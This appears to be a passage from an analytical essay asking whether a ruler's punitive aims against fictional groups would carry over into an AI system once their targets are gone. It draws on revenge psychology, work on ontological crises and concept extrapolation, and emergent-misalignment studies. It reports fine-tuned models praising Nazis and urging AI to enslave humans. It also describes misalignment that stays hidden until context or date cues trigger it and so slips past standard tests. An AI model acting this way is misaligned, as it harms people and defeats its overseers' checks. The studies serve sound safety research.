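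The satisfaction of revenge seems to depend partly on the offender's response. Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009), in *What makes revenge satisfactory*, compared offenders who suffered because of revenge with offenders who suffered by chance, and varied whether the offender understood the reason. They inferred satisfaction from how readily aggressive words came to mind in a word task. By this measure, participants were most satisfied when they had taken revenge and the offender showed that they understood why.

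In *Get the Message*, Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer found across three studies that people could accurately predict their own satisfaction if they knew whether the offender would acknowledge the punishment's message. Victims were happiest when the offender also showed a change of heart, and the researchers concluded that punishment by itself is neither satisfying nor dissatisfying. Similarly, Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues found that victims responded well to a message from the offender that showed respect for them, but better to one that admitted the wrong and promised not to repeat it.

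The largest of these experiments, reported in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!* (Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein, 2020), had 1,959 participants. It separated the wish to make offenders suffer from the wish to make them understand, and found very little evidence that people wanted suffering alone. People who would otherwise have punished harshly accepted a lighter punishment if they could tell the offender why they were being punished. A desire to improve the offender's future behaviour didn't explain this.

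Not everyone cares whether the offender understands why they are being punished. In a smaller study, Molnar and colleagues asked 194 people to imagine that a partner had unfairly given them 85 per cent of the work, and let them reduce that partner's $1 bonus. Among those who took the whole dollar, 72 per cent sent a message giving the reason, but 23 per cent sent no message. One person who sent none said the partner didn't deserve an explanation. A ruler who felt the same way could be content with a punishment the victim never understood.

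A ruler more like the majority would get little from punishing Osk's great-grandchild, because Osk can never learn the reason for the punishment. Sjöström's studies also suggested this.

These findings also give the ruler a reason to want a copy of Osk that remembered the mutiny, because it could understand why it was being punished. But the copy might be sorry, and if the ruler resembled the people in Funk's studies, its repentance would satisfy the ruler more than its pain alone.

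These findings may not apply to a dictator responding to a mutiny, since the experiments studied ordinary people responding to wrongs as small as a stolen dollar. The findings also concern what makes avengers feel better. Someone who thinks traitors ought to suffer, whether or not it makes anyone feel better, has no reason to change their mind because of them.

### Which of the ruler's hatreds would last

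Learning would be most likely to remove the aim against the Velli, provided that the ruler hated them because of the massacre. If the ruler already hated them and used the massacre as an excuse, disproving the story might change very little.

Osk, however, really did lead a mutiny. The ruler might feel less angry after learning why Osk did it, but no discovery would make Osk innocent, so a true grievance can be harder to dissolve than a false one. A ruler who wanted revenge might still give up on realizing that Osk could never understand the punishment. A retributivist ruler, who thought mutineers deserve to suffer, would not have that reason to stop.

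Better information would clear many people the ruler wrongly suspected of treason and expose some traitors the ruler had trusted. Whether the ruler would still want to punish the real traitors depends on whether the ruler feared them or thought disloyalty deserved punishment in itself.

If the ruler wanted Dray weak because he or she feared an invasion, learning that Dray had joined a peaceful federation could remove that reason. But the ruler may simply have enjoyed looking down on Dray, and nothing the ruler learned about Dray would show that the enjoyment was a mistake.

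Hatred is most likely to survive learning and reflection if the ruler was proud of it and it never depended on a factual belief. Evidence can't refute such hatred, and the ruler would have approved of any kind of reflection that preserved it.

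## How a goal is carried over when its objects are missing from the world

A ruler's wish can stay the same after the things it refers to are gone. If the census no longer lists a people called the Velli, the order to punish them doesn't specify what to do, and the system has to work out what the old name corresponds to now. This is an ontological crisis, which occurs when a system adopts a new ontology (the set of things and states it uses to describe the world) but its goal still uses terms from the old one.

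*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a machine that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The machine learned classical physics, so its goal is defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. It can't plan until it has worked out what its goal means in the new terms.

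A ruler could avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of what the machine's sensors report, for example by telling it to collect as many reports of punished Velli as possible. The possible reports stay the same whatever the machine believes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build a machine care about the world, and the machine may tamper with the signal. For the Velli, though, two centuries of forged reports would be one of the better outcomes, because the system could forge them without punishing anyone.

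### Translating the goal

De Blanc's method keeps the old goal and translates the new world into the old model's terms. The old utility function, U, scores each state in the old model. A map, φ, matches each state in the new model to an old state or a mixture of old states. The translated goal is U∘φ, which means applying φ first and then U. If φ matches a new state half to an old state that scores 1 and half to an old state that scores 0, the new state scores 0.5.

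Many maps are possible, so de Blanc needs a rule for choosing one. The rule uses a second map that runs from old states to new ones, and it checks the two maps together:

1. Take a state in the new model and an action, such as moving left.
2. Translate the state into the old model and predict there what the action will do.
3. Translate the prediction back and compare it with what the new model predicts directly.
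4. Do the same starting from the old model.
5. Check that matched states also lead the machine to expect the same sensor readings.

De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse substitute for the other. The best pair of maps has the smallest total mismatch.

### A corridor with one place too many

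De Blanc tried the method on a machine whose model of the world is a corridor with four places. The machine can step left or right, and it can detect whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for place 4 and 0 for the others. The machine then learns that the corridor has five places.

| Place in the real corridor | Old place it matches | Translated score |
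|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The machine should now stand in place 5, as most people would expect.

The map still makes mistakes. If the machine steps right from place 3, it always arrives in place 4, but the prediction made through the old model gives place 4 a probability of only 36 per cent and place 5 about 50 per cent. This is because half of place 3 corresponds to an old place that was one step from the end. No map could avoid errors altogether, since the real corridor takes four steps to cross and the one in the old model took three.

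The mistakes do no harm here, because the goal concerns the end of the corridor, where the match is almost exact. If the goal had been to stand in old place 2, the real place 2 would score 1 and place 3 about 0.5. A machine that couldn't get to place 2 would stand in place 3 instead, although nobody had asked it to.

De Blanc looked for the best map by hill climbing, which means starting from random numbers and keeping any small change that reduces the mismatch. This search can get stuck at a local optimum, a map that no small change improves even though a very different map would be better. De Blanc found several local optima, and the map in the table is the best from ten runs. Two copies of the ruler's system could therefore start from different random numbers, settle on different translations of the same order, and punish different people.

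De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, works only for a certain class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the machine's sensors and possible actions never change. The corridor is the paper's only example, so it is no evidence of how a powerful system would treat people, but it shows what such a system would have to decide.

### Taking over the enemy's place

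De Blanc wanted the map φ to depend on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. Renaming place 5 "Paris" would make no difference, because the map identifies a place by what the machine observes there and where its actions lead.

The same principle suggests that a group could become the target just by playing the old enemy's role in the model, though De Blanc doesn't discuss enemies. Suppose the system's model described the Velli mainly as people who lived by the harbour, went on strike when food prices rose, and returned to work when soldiers came. Two centuries later, dockers with no Velli ancestors live by the harbour and behave in the same way. The state in which soldiers beat the dockers matches the old state in which soldiers beat the Velli, and gets the same score. A few families who still call themselves Velli, but farm quietly inland, might instead match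 some group that the ruler never minded.

How likely this is depends on what the system can observe. If it reads birth records, and in its old model the people by the harbour always had Velli parents, the dockers' records count heavily against the match. The Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite when a translation gives zero probability to something that happens, so one perfectly reliable sign would stop the system from treating the dockers simply as Velli. A system that saw only strikes and food prices would have no such sign.

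Aims against a role should carry over most easily, since the model's structure already defines the role. The federation could take Dray's place if it holds the same border and competes for the same trade, and any general whose troops might follow an order to mutiny could take Osk's.

φ must also match every new state to some mixture of old ones, even when none of them fits. The aim against the Velli can lapse if the old model included a country without any Velli and that state best matches today's country. But a ruler who had never imagined such a country might have left that state out.

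### What today's population would score

Suppose the old model gives a score of +1 if the Velli exist and are punished, 0 if they are absent, and −1 if they live unpunished. The system now has to score today's mixed population. It could match the Velli to that population by strict reference, by descent or by abstraction, and the score depends heavily on which method it uses.

Under strict reference, today's people aren't the Velli, so the Velli count as absent whatever the system does. Suppose that under descent, today's population counts as a 10 per cent match for the Velli and a 90 per cent match for their absence. Punishing the population then scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and leaving it alone scores −0.1. Under abstraction, the system replaces "Velli" with the wider category "people", which today's population fits completely.

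| How the system reads "Velli" | Score for punishing | Score for leaving alone | Gain from punishing | Punishes at a cost of 0.05? | Punishes at a cost of 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Descent, 10% match | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| Abstraction to "people" | 1 | −1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

A system that punishes people gives up other things, such as the work they would have done. A weak match to the ruler's original targets protects people only if that loss is large, and a system that already runs the police, the banks and the food supply might lose very little.

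The 10 per cent figure is invented. On the earlier assumptions about intermarriage, the average person's ancestry is 1 per cent Velli. That would reduce the gain to 0.02, so even a cost of 0.05 would protect people. But if the system counted everyone with at least one Velli ancestor, the match would be 92 per cent and the gain would be 1.84.

Spreading the ancestry more thinly does not have to reduce the total gain either. Suppose the system scores each person separately, and the ruler's country had 100,000 Velli among 10 million people. Punishing all the Velli gained 2 × 100,000 = 200,000. Once the ancestry has spread evenly, each of the 10 million is 1 per cent Velli, and punishing everyone gains 0.02 × 10 million = 200,000. However, the system now has to punish a hundred times as many people for the same gain. Imprisoning them one by one would probably cost too much, but cutting the whole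 country's rations might not.

### When punishment only cancels a loss

The scores in this example describe an existence aim, because a system with no Velli left could raise its score by 1 by creating some and punishing them. Changing the score for punishment from +1 to 0 makes the aim conditional and removes that reason to create Velli.

The change has less effect for people who already exist. It halves the gain from punishing them, to 0.1 under descent and 1 under abstraction, but doesn't change any answer in the last two columns of the table.

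Getting rid of the Velli also satisfies the conditional aim. Unpunished Velli score −1, while punished Velli and absent Velli both score 0, so the system should choose whichever of the two takes fewer resources. Punishment has to continue for as long as there are Velli, whereas killing or expelling them all happens once, so over several centuries elimination could easily take less. If the system had also replaced "Velli" with "people", the least resource-intensive way to satisfy the aim might be human extinction. An existence aim, by contrast, gives the system a reason to keep its victims alive.

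Scoring elimination at −1 would remove this incentive, but the system would go back to punishing the Velli. They are safe from the aim itself only if leaving them alone scores at least as high as anything else the system could do to them, and a system with those scores no longer has a punitive aim.

### Pointers that lead nowhere

De Blanc's machine replaces its own model, but a similar problem arises when a system serves a person whose model was wrong from the start. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) asks what an AI system should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are, but ghosts don't exist.

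People infer most of what they value rather than observing it directly. Wentworth treats trees, cars and other people's feelings as hidden variables in a person's model of the world. To that person, each variable seems to refer to something real. "Tree" does, because examining one tree helps to predict what the next will be like, a pattern that even an alien could discover. "Ghost" probably refers to nothing. If so, a system that adopts the model of someone who believes in ghosts will make bad predictions, but in a better model that person's values about ghosts may have no meaning.

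Some of the ruler's aims may always have been about things that don't exist, like ghosts. Suppose the ruler hated the Velli for their "blood", an inherited taint that no biologist could find. Strictly speaking, the aim had no target even when the country was full of Velli. Wentworth poses this problem without solving it, so a system that discovered that the taint didn't exist would still need a rule for what to do next. It might do nothing, or it might choose the nearest real target, the people the ruler believed had the taint.

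A review posted with *The Pointers Problem* sketches a solution in which the system permanently keeps the person's original model. That model has to be loose enough to fit many possible worlds, and every new theory the system considers comes with its own translation into it. The goal then always has a meaning, but the system would also keep the category "Velli" forever, whatever it learned about biology or history. The reviewer leaves open how well a system could learn when two theories make the same predictions but translate differently into the original model. If one such theory classed the dockers as Velli and the other found no Velli anywhere, no observation could settle which was right.

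### Which concepts survive a change of model

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when an agent can be sure that its concepts can be worked out from another agent's. They assume that the two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and that each agent's concepts fully explain how those parts are related. This is then guaranteed if and only if each part alone determines the first agent's concept and, once that concept is known, neither part reveals anything more about the other.

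Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. You can measure the temperature of a gas from any reasonably large portion of it, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one portion from the exact motion of those in a distant one. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds approximately when a concept only approximately meets the conditions.

"Velli" might once have been a concept like this. If all the Velli had Velli surnames and spoke Velli at home, and nobody else did, either trait was enough to identify them. After two centuries of intermarriage, the surname would no longer identify them, because most people without a Velli surname would have Velli ancestors too. A system might still keep the old concept, but nothing would guarantee that.

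This suggests that an aim could widen without anybody being cruel. The order to make the Velli suffer combines a narrow category with broader concepts, such as people and suffering. Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that humans and AI systems share many concepts. The broad ones seem more likely to survive a change of model than the name of one small people. If "Velli" were lost and the rest survived, the remaining order would be to make people suffer.

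That is a conjecture, and the mathematics may not apply neatly to something as messy as ethnicity. In *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), a researcher learning this theory criticises existing work for its list of examples and for being vague about how the mathematics relates to them.

### Extending a concept that has come apart

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has worked for several years on concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to new circumstances while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short introduction he co-wrote, illustrates the need for it with the definition of death. People used to define death as the heart stopping. A police machine that used this definition today would arrest heart surgeons, because transplant patients' hearts stop during surgery even though the patients recover.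 The old definition worked only because a stopped heart went together with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Once medicine could stop a heart without those effects, people had to decide which of the three mattered, and they generally chose the brain.

Franklin and colleagues call this model splintering. The term "Velli" splinters in much the same way, into people with Velli ancestors, people with Velli surnames, people who speak the language and people who live by the harbour. These were the same people in the ruler's day, so we can't tell from the ruler's orders which feature mattered.

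A machine may learn to pursue a feature associated with its target without anyone noticing. Franklin and colleagues describe agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player wins by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right-hand end. Similarly, a system that had always found the Velli by the harbour could have learned to punish whoever lives there, and nobody could tell until the Velli moved.

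In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong describes a system that notices when features that used to occur together separate, and then generates several candidate goals. In one example, a machine learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". When it later sees unsmiling people with "happy" written on them, it has to consider that its goal could concern either the expression or the text. According to Armstrong, the system learns from the new pictures which features can occur separately. By the same reasoning, a system that had never encountered a Velli speaker without Velli ancestors would have no reason to ask whether the ruler had cared about language or descent.

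Armstrong says that a concept sometimes has one clear successor and sometimes several. Temperature, for instance, developed into both a quantity in physics and the study of how heat feels. One of Armstrong's favourite examples of success is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, in which later generations took a principle further than the people who wrote it had intended. Extending a punitive aim this way could be disastrous, because a system that looked for the principle behind the ruler's order might apply it to people the ruler had overlooked.

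The most recent version of the argument makes it look even less likely that such a goal would lapse. Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, observes that scientists could discard vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special force, when they no longer needed it. But a system that is supposed to avoid human suffering can't discard the concept of suffering when its model changes. It has to redefine the concept and keep pursuing the goal. This is a good rule for kind values, but applied to the order against the Velli, it would rule out the best result, in which the system concludes that "Velli" no longer refers to anyone. A method that could preserve a ruler's kindness through centuries of change could also preserve the ruler's cruelty, unless somebody told the system which values to drop.

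### Why caution may not help

Armstrong suggested to AXRP that a system with several candidate goals could often combine them cautiously instead of picking one, because most human goals have diminishing returns. People who can't say how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth still mostly want a world with both art and living people. Even a goal of making paperclips is easy to combine with human flourishing. But Armstrong warned that the approach works badly for goals in which suffering counts as good, because they are directly opposed to the goals of everyone who wants people to be happy.

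In the Velli example, caution doesn't prevent punishment even before anyone adds an opposing goal. If the system uses the original scores and gives equal weight to strict reference, descent and abstraction, punishing today's population scores (0 + 0.1 + 1) / 3, or about 0.37, and leaving it alone scores about −0.37. Punishing is better by 0.73, so the system punishes everyone even if doing so lowers the score by 0.3. A system that chose the action with the best worst-case score would do the same, because the lowest possible score is −1 for leaving people alone and −0.3 for punishing them.

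The problem is that none of the three readings penalizes harming the wrong people. Suppose strict reference instead gave −1 for punishing anyone who isn't Velli. The system that prepares for the worst would leave people alone, since punishing them could score −1.3. But the system that averages would still punish them, because it would gain 0.4 and lose only 0.3 for carrying out the punishment.

### Stopping, asking or putting the world back

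Designers can also decide in advance what a system does when its goals no longer fit the world. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2014) describes an agent that drops goals that changed circumstances have made irrelevant. The aim against the Velli would then lapse by design, provided that the agent judged it irrelevant once there were no Velli. The same step also adds goals that suit the new circumstances, so the designer has to make sure that none of them targets a new enemy.

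*Ontology-Enhanced Decision-Making for Autonomous Agents in Dynamic and Partially Observable Environments* (2024) describes a very different design. When none of the agent's goals fits the current state, the agent also rewards itself for making the world more like the previous state. At a road junction, this helps it clear an unexpected traffic jam. In the ruler's system, it could give the agent a reason to bring the Velli back. But the agent compares the present only with the moment before, so it would try to reverse the loss of the last few Velli, not rebuild the country of two centuries ago.

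Armstrong's 2026 plan is to build a system that can notice when its situation has become unfamiliar in a way that matters to its values, work out which features of the new situation are relevant, and make a decision that it checks against outside feedback. Armstrong presents the plan as a research programme to develop these abilities, so it does not describe an existing system. Noticing alone might save the Velli's descendants, if the system stopped whenever the match was poor.

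The designers would have to define a poor match carefully. Suppose the system acts only on matches of at least 90 per cent. The 10 per cent match by descent fails this test, but the rule that counts anyone with a Velli ancestor gives 92 per cent and passes. Abstracting the category to "person" also passes, because it includes everybody. A safe test would also have to measure how far the system had moved from the ruler's original category.

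Stopping can also cause harm. If the prisons run automatically, a system that does nothing may leave everyone inside, so its designers would need to specify that stopping includes opening the doors.

Asking a human would avoid some of this guesswork, but the answer may depend on how the system words the question. An official who would approve "continue the measures against the Velli" might be horrified by "imprison 9.2 million people because each of them has at least one Velli ancestor", though both could describe the same policy. Choosing the relevant features therefore matters even when a person makes the final decision.

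The system may also have caused the change it needs to detect. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), a fixed set of values will eventually fit the world badly because the system's own work changes what the categories mean. Two centuries of persecution would give families reason to change their names and burn their records. Over time, "Velli" might come to mean only the people listed as Velli in the system's files. The match would then be perfect by definition, so a system designed to stop when the match was poor would continue.

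## What language models learn from narrow harmful training

A system can carry an order over to a new world only if it holds that order. Developers train today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, on examples rather than writing goals into them directly, and find out afterwards what the models learned. A ruler's engineers might train one on thousands of records in which the state punishes Osk and the Velli. The model could learn a narrow rule about those people, or a general character, such as that of a cruel official, that affects how it treats everyone.

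The experiments closest to the ruler's case train models on bad code, bad advice or poisonous recipes and then test them on other topics. They are only proxies, because none gives a model punitive aims and then removes the targets, and most use models that are older or much smaller than today's strongest.

### How insecure code led to praise for Nazis

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. But it also showed emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour beyond the task it was trained on. Some of its answers to harmless questions unrelated to programming praised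 Nazi ideology, gave dangerous advice or recommended that AI enslave humanity.

The main test had eight open-ended questions, including one about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored the answers for harm. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, up from 0 per cent before the training. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models, so more capable systems may be more prone to the problem. The rate also depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate in the original experiment was only 6 per cent on a broader set of 48 questions.

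In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The model trained on these examples didn't become broadly misaligned. They suggest that the intention behind the examples matters more than their content. Someone who secretly puts flaws in other people's code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but there's no reason to think that of someone who writes flawed code to help a teacher.

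The ruler's records could suggest a stern but law-abiding official if they show courts sentencing mutineers for a stated offence, or someone cruel if they show the same sentences imposed with no reason given or with obvious relish. Two rulers who imposed identical punishments might therefore end up with very different systems.

Betley and colleagues also tested models trained to comply with harmful requests. These models did what users asked but did not show the same broad misalignment, which suggests that training can produce obedience without malice. A system that had learned only to obey a cruel ruler might do nothing once the orders stopped, unless somebody else began giving them.

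Emergent misalignment is the best evidence that an aim could widen, but it does not show that the model has gained a new goal. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed". Four out of five answers from the fine-tuned GPT-4o were not misaligned, which is hard to reconcile with a settled aim of making people suffer.

### A component that bad characters share

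One explanation is that narrow training makes more active something like a bad character that the model had already learned from its earlier training text. Betley and colleagues cite work by Wang and others, who found an internal "toxic persona" feature that grew stronger when a model was trained to write insecure code and then became active in conversations about other subjects.

Nadaf tested this idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters. Each layer represents a piece of text as 5,120 numbers. Nadaf gave the model the same text twice, first as the words of a dangerously reckless speaker and then as those of a careful one. Because the text was identical, the difference between the two sets of numbers reflected the change of speaker.

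Nadaf did this in four unrelated domains, including code and sport, and extracted four main directions of difference from each. The sets of directions overlapped by about 51 per cent on average, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for random sets. The model seems to represent a reckless programmer and a reckless sports adviser in partly the same way. Nadaf calls the shared part a persona subspace.

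Nadaf then removed this component from the model's internal activity throughout a round of harmful training. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to 0 per cent. Removing a random component of the same size left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Nadaf also added the component to the original model, which had received no harmful training, as it answered questions. The rate of misaligned answers rose with the amount added, reaching 45.4 per cent, while adding a random component had no effect.

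If the same holds for cruelty, a system could learn to be cruel in general from examples about Osk alone, because the general character was there before the training began. But Nadaf studied recklessness in one fairly small model, and the component may do more than make a character bad, because removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful task. Perhaps giving reckless advice on one subject is part of being a reckless character, so the model can't learn one without the other. This can't be determined from the experiment, because Nadaf measured the narrow task and the broad harm on the same alignment scale.

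Nadaf's results also suggest that officials who inherited the ruler's system would find it hard to remove the cruelty afterwards. Removing the component from an already misaligned model while it answered questions eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit it out of the model's stored weights failed. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which pushing a model away from the bad persona during training raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent.

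### Harm that appears only in familiar settings

A system that stops punishing people may still aim to punish them. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a collection of recipes in which every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and all the others were safe. When fish recipes made up 20 per cent of the collection, the model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. The researchers then reworded the same questions to relate to the sea, for example by changing a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip. On three such questions, 1.4, 4.3 and 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

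These rates are low, and the researchers picked those three questions to illustrate the effect. The effect was much stronger when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. In one version of the test, they told the model to format its answer as Python code, although the questions had nothing to do with programming.

| Model | Insecure code in the training mix | Misaligned answers, ordinary format | Misaligned answers, code format |
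|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

One ordinary conversation for every nine pieces of insecure code was enough to hide almost all the misalignment from the standard test.

Further training on good data reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. After training on 10,000 ordinary conversations, a GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code almost never gave misaligned answers in the usual format, but it did so 0.41 per cent of the time in the code format. That would be a small risk in a single conversation, but if the rate carried over to a system that made a million decisions about citizens in a setting similar to its harmful training, about 4,100 would be harmful.

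The researchers also studied models that had learned to adopt Hitler's persona under certain conditions. A precaution during training reduced the share of answers in which the models identified as Hitler from 31 per cent to 1 per cent or less in seven of ten runs. But the share rose to nearly 100 per cent when the test repeated an instruction from the training, and the persona sometimes returned under loosely similar instructions or ones with the opposite meaning. Misaligned answers increased much less, from 6 to 13 per cent, so a model can identify as a dictator almost every time without consistently answering as one would expect a dictator to.

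A date can change which character a model acts as. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained on the good Terminator's goals adopted the bad Terminator's goals when told that the year was 1984.

The ruler's system might behave similarly. It could treat the harbour's residents decently for decades, until a clerk used one of the old deportation forms or somebody put a historical register back online. Inspectors who had tested it only with modern paperwork would have seen no warning.

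### A harmless lesson applied to the wrong subjects

Redirection may not require a bad character. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on advice that was acceptable in its context. In one set of 1,000 examples, the advice was to choose animals by sex, which is normal in breeding and farming. The researchers then asked the models 1,000 questions about people, on topics such as fairness at work. Depending on the model, 29 to 51 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.6 to 3.4 per cent before training.

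They found the same pattern, which they call context confusion, with two other subjects.

| Acceptable training examples | Subject of the test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing animals by sex | Equality between men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy of people such as app users | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Describing dangerous acts, such as animals jumping off cliffs | Human safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

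The models carried over one harmful habit, mostly within the matching subject, without becoming generally misaligned. On the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used, the models trained on animal breeding gave misaligned answers at most 1.8 per cent of the time.

Bakman and colleagues traced the problem to how the models represented the questions. Asking which calf to keep can take much the same form as asking which applicant to hire, and the models represented the two kinds of question similarly even before the training. When training changed the response to one kind, it also changed the response to the other. This resembles the formal translation, in which dockers could replace the Velli by playing the same role in the model, except that here the language models learned the correspondence.

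The researchers worded the test questions to resemble the training examples. Rewording them reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it, so shared vocabulary explains only part of the effect. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model might be better at telling animals from people.

The most worrying result for the Velli's neighbours is that, in the privacy experiment, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples didn't reliably help. Adding good examples about the affected subject did help, but to write them for this system, a designer would need to know in advance which people it might confuse with the Velli. Nobody could write such examples about the dockers two centuries before they move in.

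### Whether prejudice spreads between groups

The training in these experiments contained no hatred, so the people in them weren't substitutes for a hated group. No study found so far trains a model to be prejudiced against one group and measures whether the prejudice spreads to others. *Helping Friends, Harming Foes* comes closest. It trains models to help users who share a certain preference and harm those who don't, then looks for the same behaviour with new topics and tasks.

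An older experiment shows that models pick up hostility easily. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) trained several small models on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats, then had them complete sentences that began "They are" or "We are". The odds of a negative sentence were about 1.8 times as high for "They are" as for "We are" before the training, and 6.5 times as high afterwards. When the researchers removed hostile sentences about outsiders and flattering sentences about insiders from the tweets, the bias fell to around its original level or below.

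The prompt didn't specify who "they" were, so the models could supply any enemy. One model trained on Republican tweets wrote about "the evil Democrats who have failed America", which is the old target. Hu and colleagues didn't measure hostility towards other named groups.

Researchers can also make a model hostile without training it. In an experiment reported in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), they strengthened an internal direction linked to hostility and told the model that a member of "Group B" was talking during a film. The model's planned response went from a polite request to violence, and in some cases killing. Group B was only a label, so this hostility doesn't seem to depend on any particular enemy, although the researchers both induced the hostility and chose its target.

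Work on reducing prejudice gives some idea of how a model's attitudes to different groups are connected. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) reports that training a model to be less biased about gender also made it less biased about other characteristics. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models on gender questions and tested them on nine characteristics. Overall fairness improved for most characteristics, but on questions that didn't contain enough information to answer, all three models became more biased about physical appearance, and bias also grew for sexual orientation and disability.

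*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) likewise reports both helpful and harmful side effects, and the largest of both were in questions about religion. So changing how a model treats one group can change how it treats another, for better or worse. A trained hatred of the Velli might spread to other minorities, but we can't predict from these results whether it would, or to which ones.

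The correct answer to the questions that Paraschou and colleagues found most troublesome was that nobody could tell. The ruler's system would face similar questions. Without clear evidence about who counts as Velli, it should often give the same answer, but its ability to do so may be the first thing to fail.

### What seems to decide between the patterns

The apparent intention behind the examples matters, but the evidence for this is less clear than it first seemed. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment in which users asked for insecure code to use in teaching. On ordinary questions, GPT-4.1 again gave almost no misaligned answers. When the questions resembled the teaching requests, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, while GPT-4o's rate stayed below half a per cent.

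Nadaf tried the same comparison on the 14-billion-parameter model. The first step of training pushed it towards misalignment slightly more when the insecure code had no innocent explanation. But after 375 steps, the models trained on code with an innocent explanation gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for those trained on code without one. A good reason for punishing Osk might therefore reduce the spread of cruelty in one system and do nothing in another.

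A stated reason may also fail if the model has grounds to reject it. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained a model on false answers with no harmful content. After training on slightly wrong mathematics answers, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4 per cent of the time, compared with over 60 per cent after training on absurd ones. The more strongly the model had favoured the true answer before training, the more misaligned it became. The researchers think the cause is a conflict between what the model states and what it still represents as true.

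They also taught a model single false facts in two ways. One set of examples contained instructions to assert the false fact, and the other described a world in which it was true. The second method produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

This suggests an unpleasant choice for anyone training a system on the story of the Velli massacre. If the system's other information contradicts the story, training it to repeat the lie could damage its character more broadly and make it a danger to everyone. If the ruler surrounds the lie with consistent false history, the system may behave better in general but be more convinced that the Velli are guilty, which would make it a danger mainly to them.

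The mix of training data affects whether the harm is visible. Betley and colleagues cite a finding that insecure code had to make up at least 75 per cent of the data to cause emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment in the code format with as little as 5 per cent insecure code. Both results can hold if good examples teach a model when to behave well. Most of what the ruler's system learns will concern taxes, roads and school places, so its punitive aim seems more likely to lie dormant than to make it constantly cruel.

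Earlier training may also matter. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this with an artificial data set. On the hardest task, models that had seen more misaligned responses during initial training carried later harmful training into other domains at roughly double the rate, 15 per cent instead of 7. On the easiest task, the rate hardly changed. A system trained on the archives of a brutal state could start out closer to general cruelty than the models in these experiments.

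According to *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, misalignment appears more readily when the training examples and test questions have a similar underlying structure, and when a question leaves room for a coherent harmful answer. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a question before the harmful training helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. So inspectors could, in principle, estimate which groups were most at risk before the ruler's system harmed any of them.

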